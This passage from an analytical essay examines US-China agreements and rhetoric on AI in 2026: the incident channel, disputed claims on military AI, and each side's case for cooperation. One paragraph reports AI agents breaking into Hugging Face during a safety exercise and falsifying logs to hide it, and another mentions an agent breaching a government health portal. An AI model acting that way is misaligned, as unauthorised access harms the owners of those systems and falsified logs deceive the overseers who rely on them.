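Xi's state visit to the United States lasted from 23 to 25 September 2026. On the afternoon of the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. But late that night the White House published a list of results, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on Saturday 26 September.

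| Subject | White House list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| The term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |
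| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |

Apart from the term, the two governments' accounts of what they agreed on AI match almost word for word. They promised to talk and to open a channel, but neither list restricts what a government or company may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though it cites analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

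The lists also share a sentence about the relationship as a whole, which the leaders want to build "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In May the American version was only "fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The White House added "respect" in September without defining it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that respect includes respecting each country's choice of social system, and that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". His remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a supplement giving the Chinese side's account.

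Nixon and Brezhnev renounced "unilateral advantage" in 1972 and then quarrelled about what it meant. A similar quarrel over "fairness" is easy to foresee now, because Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race. An American official can accept the word but would find it hard to accept Wang's definition of it.

Xi discussed AI at some length in his talks with Trump on 24 September. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted them to work together to keep AI under human control and prevent its misuse, though he did not say which uses he had in mind.

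### Superintelligence or artificial intelligence

Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean advanced AI in general, though in technical writing it means AI far beyond human ability. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the old name, artificial intelligence, undersold the technology and that he hoped other countries would adopt the new one, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*. In the same speech he repeated his firm opposition to regulating AI.

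After his talks with Xi, Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, Mint reports. By Friday night, the White House was describing this as an agreement between the two leaders.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded the next day, when a reporter asked about it. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the ministry attached importance to the American position and respected the Americans' "choice of the term". The Chinese text, Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence throughout. The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could discuss it further and seek consensus.

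If the two presidents had already agreed on a name, they would not need to seek consensus about it, so the ministry was most likely saying politely that there was no agreement, without directly contradicting Trump. Xi may well have said something courteous about the name in private. In November, Trump again told reporters that Xi liked it.

Brezhnev persuaded Nixon to sign the phrase "peaceful coexistence", but Chinese officials had no similar success with Trump. They also had no need to argue over wording, because each government was publishing its own list of what they had agreed. The Shanghai Communiqué set out the two sides' differences in one document, but a reader in 2026 has to compare two documents to find them.

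The difference in wording probably has little practical effect for now. It could matter if a later American administration read "SI incidents" in the technical sense, because an accident caused by a less capable system would then fall outside the channel under the American text but not the Chinese one.

### The channel for incidents

The September lists do not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel when he met Chinese officials before the summit, but that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which is a little misleading. The two leaders who used the 1963 hotline knew that they most needed to discuss a nuclear attack, whereas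 an AI incident could be almost anything from a data breach to a power cut.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American government's broadcaster, VOA, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

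Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold is much higher than Triolo's and might exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which Triolo's would include. A low threshold would give officials regular practice in using the channel, but it would also mean many reports about minor events and telling a rival more about one's own laboratories. With a high threshold, officials might first use the channel in the middle of an emergency.

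Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said that news of an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Her distinction matters because a government might report an accident to show that it was not an attack, but would be unlikely to report its own attack. The other side would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since an AI channel would not stop a government from lying about an accident, as Soviet officials did about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk.

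Triolo also described what has to happen before a channel can work:

1. Each government needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to it.
2. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.
3. They probably need technical staff for the job, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.
4. They need to protect the sensitive information they exchange, or the channel may not last.

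The opening step is harder than it looks because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that a company has concealed. The step also links the channel to domestic regulation, which Trump had just opposed at the United Nations.

The specialists had modest hopes for the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the two countries could agree on, because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was for each government to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

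### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese account included a call for greater coordination on AI safety but did not address the chip controls. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control".

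When Trump addressed the summit, by contrast, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it".

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", and said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a significant change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China, but notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump may see no contradiction with his speech in Shenzhen if by "globalist" rules he means those of an international body, not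 a deal between two leaders. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (The Epoch Times, 2026) quotes Trump telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Bessent made the most specific claim, in a CNBC interview the same day (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement in three ways that are not equivalent.

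| Bessent's words | What they would rule out |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Any decision by a machine alone, including a drone's choice of target |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Machines acting alone in large operations, but not necessarily in small ones |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the launch of a large operation by a machine |

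A drone that chose its own targets after a general had ordered the attack would break Bessent's first version of the rule but not his last. The difference matters in practice to the American armed forces. Frudd notes that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

No published Chinese text confirms Bessent's claim. VOA reports that neither side included the agreement in a written statement after the talks, and the White House did not answer Frudd's newspaper's request for further comment before publication. Xi's remark about human control comes closest to confirming the claim, but it concerns AI in general and does not mention armies. He had said much the same in September, when nobody announced a military agreement. Xi may have accepted the principle in conversation. But both governments published their 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, so a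 reader could hold either of them to it, whereas for this agreement we have only the word of Bessent, the American treasury secretary.

Even an agreed text would need to define involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research organisation, told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The Chinese army has wanted AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents. An officer with a few seconds to approve a recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it. Liao also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

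### What they have not agreed

By late November 2026 neither government appeared to have announced a session of the dialogue, although both had scheduled one for November or earlier and VOA had expected it around the Shenzhen summit. In September both had referred to the "next" exchange without saying when the previous one took place. There was also no public sign that the incident channel was working. The two governments had agreed in September "to establish" it. Two months later The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, and said its scope and operation remained unclear.

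The two armed forces continued their regular meetings. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. In Shenzhen the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could eventually give the AI talks a timetable.

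Several larger questions remain open:

- **Development.** Neither government has promised to limit the size, abilities or release of any AI system. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but nothing of the kind appears in either government's list.
- **The threshold.** The two governments have not published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or the names of the offices that would send and receive the reports.
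- **Verification.** No published text gives either side a way to check what the other does. Checking would be especially hard for human control of weapons, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot show whether a person or a program chose the target.
- **Chips.** American export controls remain outside the AI agreements, and Beijing still objects to them.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the Group of 20 leading economies in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had removed much of the summit's agenda. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the two leaders are expected to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. The report lists no AI items for the meeting. Sun Chenghao told The Straits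 Times that the test of all these meetings was whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements, so that not every dispute had to wait for the two presidents.

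## How Chinese officials and scholars justify AI cooperation with the United States

Chinese officials were explaining why countries should cooperate on AI well before Xi and Trump agreed to talk about it. They tell foreigners that AI endangers everyone and that rules on AI should apply equally to all states, but they tell party members mainly that China must catch up in AI, use it throughout the economy and keep it under control. The two audiences overlap, as Khrushchev's did. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi was addressing both the nation and the world when he spoke about AI in Shanghai in July 2026.

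### What officials tell foreigners

Xi announced China's first general proposal for governing AI to foreign leaders in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which states that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity". It warns that terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse the technology, and asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

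Much of the rest lists what China wants from other governments, particularly the United States, although the ministry did not name it. The ministry said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their social system. It opposed drawing ideological lines to obstruct other countries. It also opposed "unilateral coercive measures", a year after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Its objection to using AI to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order" extended the old fear of peaceful evolution to AI.

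In July 2025 the ministry published a longer *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which calls AI an international public good and says countries can gain its benefits while keeping it safe "only through global solidarity". Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan for winning the AI race.

In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked how people would get along with thinking machines. He wanted AI to be a trusted tool and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In the passage on safety, he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Fortune (2026) reports this remark alongside the American-led restrictions that have kept some of the most advanced technologies from China. Xi was asking his listeners to treat loss of control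 and American chip controls as parts of the same problem, though many who worried about loss of control had no objection to the chip controls.

Xi mentioned the United States only once, as the place where young scholars proposed the idea of AI seventy years ago. Both he in Shanghai and the ministry in 2023 were addressing every government, especially those of poorer countries, and neither argued for cooperating with Washington in particular. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina writes that policymakers in Washington will dismiss lines like Xi's but are not the target audience. China also used the Shanghai conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance.

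Chinese officials therefore had to present the September 2026 agreement between two rivals, China and Trump's United States, as a service to other countries. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the new dialogue "an important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That argument also helps them avoid the complaint that Chinese editors made against Khrushchev in 1963, that two powers had no right to settle the world's affairs between them.

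### From the Five Principles to a shared future

Officials support these statements with a few standard phrases. Since 2013, Xi has used "a community with a shared future for mankind" to describe a world whose countries accept that their interests are bound together. He connected the phrase to older doctrine in *Carrying Forward the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence* (Xi, 2024), a speech he gave in June 2024 at a ceremony for the principles' seventieth anniversary. He said the principles had guided relations between countries with different social systems, and that his vision was the best way to "sustain, promote and upgrade" them. CGTN (2024) reported that a state publisher had also issued the speech to Chinese readers, as a booklet for bookshops across the country.

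The upgrade filled a gap in Zhou Enlai's five rules, which did not mention a shared danger. Xi added that all countries are aboard one "giant ship" carrying everyone's hopes of prosperity and the continuation of the human species. He did not mention AI, but an official could use the speech to defend AI talks. The official could argue that the American system is no obstacle to an agreement under the old rules, and that the two countries share a fate. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson had already linked the 2023 initiative to the vision of a shared future, China Daily reported.

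Gorbachev also appealed to interests common to all humanity, but he did so to justify concessions. Xi asked other countries to respect each nation's "core interests", which for China include its claim to Taiwan and its political system. He said that no country could have absolute security, which suggests restraint on all sides, but also that every increase in China's strength improves the prospects for world peace. If so, a treaty that limited China's strength would make the world less safe. Khrushchev made a similar claim in 1956, which raises the same difficulty.

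Another phrase, "balancing development and security", is an instruction to officials to pursue growth while guarding against danger. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies, and in party usage national security means, first of all, the security of the party's rule. An official can therefore apply the phrase to a model that escapes its tests, a foreign hacker, or a chatbot answer about Tiananmen Square that contradicts the party line.

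In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop with both speed and stability. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, gave a stronger warning in 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". His remark appears in MIRI's compilation *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding Chinese statements of this kind. Neither man said whether speed or stability should take priority when they conflict, and any limit on AI would depend on the answer.

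"AI under human control" is also a broad phrase. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" is narrower, and she describes the Shanghai speech as Xi's first known use of the term for a danger specific to AI. But she doubts that China's leaders have adopted Western safety researchers' fear that a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend.

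Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks Chinese leaders became more interested in the safety of the underlying models as China's models approached the level of American ones. She leaves open whether this change is strategic or opportunistic. It may be neither, because leaders find it easier to take a danger seriously when their own country's laboratories can produce it. Soviet leaders, similarly, changed their doctrine on war only after they began testing hydrogen bombs.

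Xi's formula for relations with the United States, which he put to Biden in November 2021, is "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation". Khrushchev told his followers that socialism would win the peaceful contest, but Xi describes cooperation as "win-win", meaning that nobody has to lose. Before the Shanghai conference, a commentary in People's Daily, the party newspaper, published under the pen name Huan Yu Ping (2026), likewise called on countries to discard "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games".

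Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, applied the idea to AI in Phoenix TV's *为何此时推进AI对话？* (2026), an interview broadcast during Xi's visit to Washington. He said that out-of-control AI would threaten all humanity, and that cooperation would make AI's development more stable and predictable, let each country learn from the other's strengths, and take both further than they could get alone. Two hostile governments could achieve the first of these gains by exchanging warnings, but the other two require the United States to share more of its technology with China, and US policy is to share less.

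### What the party tells its members

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, which officials throughout the country had to study and carry out. The committee promised a system for supervising AI safety, in a passage on public security that also covers cybersecurity, but did not connect it with the United States. A study guide for officials went further, saying that AI would affect the fate of all mankind and must remain controllable, but it used this point to argue for earlier regulation in China.

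On 25 April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. According to the official summary, he stressed self-reliance and told officials to concentrate the country's resources on advanced chips and basic software. He also spoke of unprecedented risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he did again in Shanghai. International cooperation came near the end, after the points about closing the gap with foreign rivals. There he called AI a public good and promised to help poorer countries. Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, so Xi may have said more.

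Xi has since sounded more worried when speaking to Chinese audiences. In a speech to the country's scientists on 8 July 2026, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a rhetorical escalation.

Party publications discuss AI in Marxist terms, but they mostly apply these terms to China itself. Two days before the Shanghai speech, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled "Let technology always remain a human tool" (in translation) by Wen Ping, another pen name. Arcesati reads the essay as taking a broad view of human control, which includes people keeping their own judgment and power. In *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2026) argued that AI was transforming the forces and relations of production, Marx's terms for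 the means of making things and for who owns and controls them. Zhang was writing for Study Times, the newspaper of the party's central school. An article on the Marxism Research Network describes the core contradiction as the need to balance the growing autonomy of algorithms against political control.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has warned that "anti-China hostile forces abroad" could use manipulated algorithms to incite unrest, a danger that China does not share with the United States (Global Times, 2025). The ministry said certain Western countries were already running large numbers of online accounts and exploiting labour disputes and arguments between men and women to destabilise Chinese society. Yet it has also called for global governance of AI, according to Cai in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*. An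 official who took both statements seriously would want an agreement with the Americans but watch them closely while negotiating it.

State media described cooperation more warmly to the general public after the Washington summit. On 27 September a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that China and the United States had to fight side by side against the challenges of AI, as they had on climate change. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that the account examined Xi's remark at the White House that the two countries should "develop well and manage well" AI. It interpreted "develop well" as progress and shared benefits, and "manage well" as preventing misuse and loss of control.

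CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme published on 5 October, presented a survival argument for cooperation. It retold the Cuban missile crisis and the origin of the hotline, with interviews of relatives of Kennedy and Khrushchev. It also showed the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war in the 1950s because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. Hinton's date is somewhat early, since the two powers signed their first important nuclear agreements in 1963, but his argument is close to Kennedy's.

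The programme relied on Hinton and the two families to give its argument authority, and did not draw on Marx or party doctrine. Its examples of AI going wrong were American. In one, a military intelligence system mistook an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and American forces prepared to board it. A viewer could reasonably conclude that AI threatens everybody, or that the Americans are careless with it and China is the responsible power.

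### Liu Chong's common vocabulary

The most practical Chinese case for cooperation comes from Liu Chong. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his article on 30 September 2026, less than a week after the summit. According to *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, Choi's Korean news report based on the Post's account, Liu's central idea is to separate technological competition from the management of AI risks. Liu expects the competition to continue and perhaps intensify, and he wants minimum arrangements for managing risk that would survive it.

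Liu wrote that the two countries need not adopt the same industrial policy. Nor need they share core technology or the parameters of their models, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They do need terms and standards that governments, companies and researchers on both sides understand in the same way. He gave three questions on which they should agree:

1. How much independent action by an AI system is dangerous?
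2. Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
3. At what point should a developer slow down or stop training because the risk has grown?

A sceptical colleague would find it hard to call this a surrender, because China would hand over no technology and the rivalry would continue. Liu relies on professional expertise and his institute's standing, and in Choi's account he cites no doctrine. An answer to his second question would also supply the definition of an incident that the September agreement lacks. The American and Soviet navies made a similar bargain in 1972, when they agreed on rules for avoiding collisions but did not limit the size of their fleets.

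Liu's proposal is weaker on how firm the rules should be. He thinks AI changes too quickly for governments to fix red lines, so he prefers that they adjust their response as the danger changes. But if the two governments agreed on an answer to any of his three questions, that answer would be a red line. If each side may move it when it judges that the risk has changed, they could repeat the American and Soviet quarrel over "restraint".

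He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the leading American models are closed to outsiders. Chinese companies more often publish their models' parameters, so they would give up less by being more open. Publishing the parameters lets outsiders examine a model, but it also lets anyone misuse the model, and the company cannot undo the release.

Liu does not speak for the government, but an institute under the security ministry would be unlikely to publish an idea the ministry considered dangerous. His article is therefore good evidence that Chinese experts are allowed to argue this way, but much weaker evidence that China's negotiators will.

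Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) make a similar argument, mostly to Americans. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) called AI safety one of the few areas left for meaningful cooperation. In a later article for the American magazine Foreign Policy, which CISS reprinted, Xiao proposed organising the talks around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole. In its introduction to the Chinese translation, CISS said continued dialogue was strategically necessary but could not end the rivalry. By June 2026, CISS scholars had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, according to the Chinese edition of a CISS essay collection.

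### Suspicion of American safety talk

Other Chinese writers suspect that Americans use AI safety to hold China back. In June, People's Daily Online (2026) accused some American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI with "false narratives" and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation. The same article defended working with the United States on AI development and governance. Even Xiao complains that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates policy discussions in Washington.

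This suspicion has reasonable grounds. American officials defend their chip controls on national security grounds, and the controls also slow China's companies. Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the world to slow development of the most advanced AI, and he has long supported the chip controls. A general slowdown might therefore preserve an American lead. Mao's government suspected much the same of the test ban in 1963.

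But an argument can suit the person who makes it and still be correct. OpenAI agents did break into Hugging Face, whatever Washington's motives were. Chinese technical experts have also begun to name the dangers that worry Americans. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Because a Chinese standards committee put these dangers in its own document, Chinese officials can hardly dismiss them as American inventions.

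However, the framework is only guidance. Zhao contrasts it with Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, who would have continuing access to models during training. Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public, but current rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role during development.

Kyle Chan of Brookings, writing before the Washington summit, doubted that China would agree to slow down. In *China is scared of AI*, he explains that Chinese companies are also trying to use AI to build better AI, but they have less computing power and think the point where this could escape human control is still far off. If anything, they are trying to move faster. Chinese policymakers worry more about faked videos of political leaders, chatbots that make users dependent on them, and unrest that could threaten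 the party. But Chan sees them taking cyberattacks more seriously since April, when Anthropic announced a model with much greater hacking ability.

Chinese leaders have so far responded to the idea of a slowdown mainly by asking for both safety and growth. Neither their list of results from September nor Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen includes slower development. Xi had warned in Shanghai, before Amodei's proposal, that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustice" for poorer countries. By that reasoning, a pause agreed by the leading countries would be unfair.

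### The missing explanation for party members

None of these party texts explains why it would serve socialism to help the United States avoid an AI disaster, for example by warning American officials about a fault in an American model. The texts do say that AI must stay controllable, that China must rely on itself and that mankind shares a future.

Xi Jinping has made an argument that could partly justify AI cooperation, though he was not discussing AI. In January 2013 he told new members of the Central Committee that capitalism would die out and socialism would win, but only after a long historical process. Until then, he said, the party had to prepare for a long period of both cooperation and struggle between the two systems. *Qiushi* published the passage in 2019. A party lecturer could add that socialism needs this time, and that an accident in an American AI laboratory could deprive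 China of some of it. The Soviet Central Committee made a similar argument in 1963, when it wrote that the atomic bomb does not distinguish between classes.

The party may not have needed the argument yet. Officials have agreed only to talk and to report incidents, which demands very little of China, and Xi does not need to win over a legislature. Officials also have reasons to avoid the argument. In the same 2013 speech, Xi said the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its party had repudiated its own history and leaders, so a lecturer who sounded like Gorbachev would be taking a risk. It would be safer at home to say that cooperation gave socialism time to defeat capitalism, but Americans would also read that argument.

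The party may also have explained the matter in documents that outsiders have not seen. In the 1970s Geng Biao told Chinese officials, in a talk marked top secret, that China could use the Americans. This idea was less explicit in public texts of the time.

Describing cooperation as "win-win" is enough to justify exchanging information, because both sides gain from it. The two governments would need a further justification if they took up Liu's third question, because a company that has to stop training a model loses something, and so does a party that has told its members to catch up.

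## How Americans justify AI cooperation with China

American officials have told the public that the country is in an AI race it must win. In President Trump's words, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Americans who take this literally will want to know why their government is offering to warn China about accidents. People who favour the talks have given four main kinds of answer.

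| Argument | Shared danger | Still contested | Why talking is not defeat | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation from strength | Misuse by outsiders, misunderstandings between the governments | Who leads in AI | America leads, so it can set the terms | The president |
| Common threat | Criminals with powerful models, AI acting without permission | Almost everything else | Neither country gains from such a disaster | Researchers and recent incidents |
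| Managed competition | A crisis or war that neither side wants | Military, economic and political influence | The rivalry goes on within limits | Former officials and the record of earlier policy |
| Pacing | AI that improves faster than people learn to control it | Chips and the lead | Chip controls keep America ahead while it slows down | The head of an AI company |

### Talking because America leads

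Treasury Secretary Bessent has made the argument from strength most often. During the Beijing summit in May, he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world".

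Bessent was blunter at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June. He ranked the danger of China getting ahead above concerns about safety and lost jobs, and said the Chinese would talk only because "we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Nitze argued in NSC 68 that strength must come before serious negotiation, and Reagan said in 1984 that he could negotiate because America was strong again. Like them, Bessent reassures listeners who fear that talking is a sign of weakness. But he explains why China would want to talk, not why the United States should. If a Chinese lead is the biggest risk, an American could reasonably prefer to put the effort into staying ahead.

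Before the September summit, Bessent began to say more about what the United States had to gain. He told Curi and Caputo that America remained the leader but was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and a split between the two countries' systems (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). At the time, the administration was flatly rejecting AI companies' calls to slow development.

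Bessent made his fullest case for the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. The American bishops gave much the same warning about the Soviet Union in 1983, and they too recommended negotiations. Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

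That exchange is hard to reconcile with what he said in June. A developer who learns a better way to find faults in a model also learns what to fix, so an exchange of testing methods might help Chinese companies catch up. Bessent could answer that a faulty Chinese model endangers Americans too, but then he would have to admit that some risks matter more than America's lead.

He said he had begun this work "at President Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs and two thirds of the Senate for the test ban, but Trump could start a dialogue without anyone's approval. Trump's word may be enough to persuade supporters who trust him but distrust China. It would help much less in defending a treaty, or in keeping the talks going under a president who disliked them.

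### Criminals, terrorists and AI agents

Bessent's May interview came soon after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Officials feared criminals or terrorists might use such a model to disrupt financial markets. Lawder reports that the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks repair their systems.

A gang that can break into American banks can probably break into Chinese ones. Both governments can want to stop it without trusting each other, just as Washington and Moscow could in 1968 when they wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, if AI makes it easier for small groups to produce them.

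Acting on this shared interest could still hurt China, because criminals can also use the models whose parameters Chinese companies publish. Bessent expected the September talks to cover both open and closed models, so he may have had this in mind. Some American agencies also regard Chinese companies as part of the threat. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes a warning from the FBI and two other agencies that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. The developers allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

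Rendall and colleagues base their case for cooperation on the danger of AI itself. They say a race to build AI far more capable than people would carry three risks. The United States might lose the race. The race might lead to war, because each government would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or people might lose control of the technology, in which case it would hardly matter who had been ahead, because an AI system that nobody controlled would probably not distinguish between Americans and Chinese.

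In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how the choice looks to someone who favours racing. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as able as the best people at every mental task. Applying their example to the United States and China gives these payoffs, with the American result first. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| | China holds back | China races |
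|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

America does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose that a race by either country creates a risk of losing control, and that this risk costs each of them 2 points.

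| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

America now does better by holding back if China does too, scoring 3 points instead of 2, but it still does better by racing if China races. Each government therefore has a reason to keep an agreement as long as it is confident that the other will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that American behaviour affects China's decisions.

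The temptation to cheat depends on the size of the risk. If the risk took only half a point from each country, America would get 3.5 by racing alone and would still be tempted to cheat. So Americans who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether China has any reason to keep its word.

### Managed competition before Trump's return

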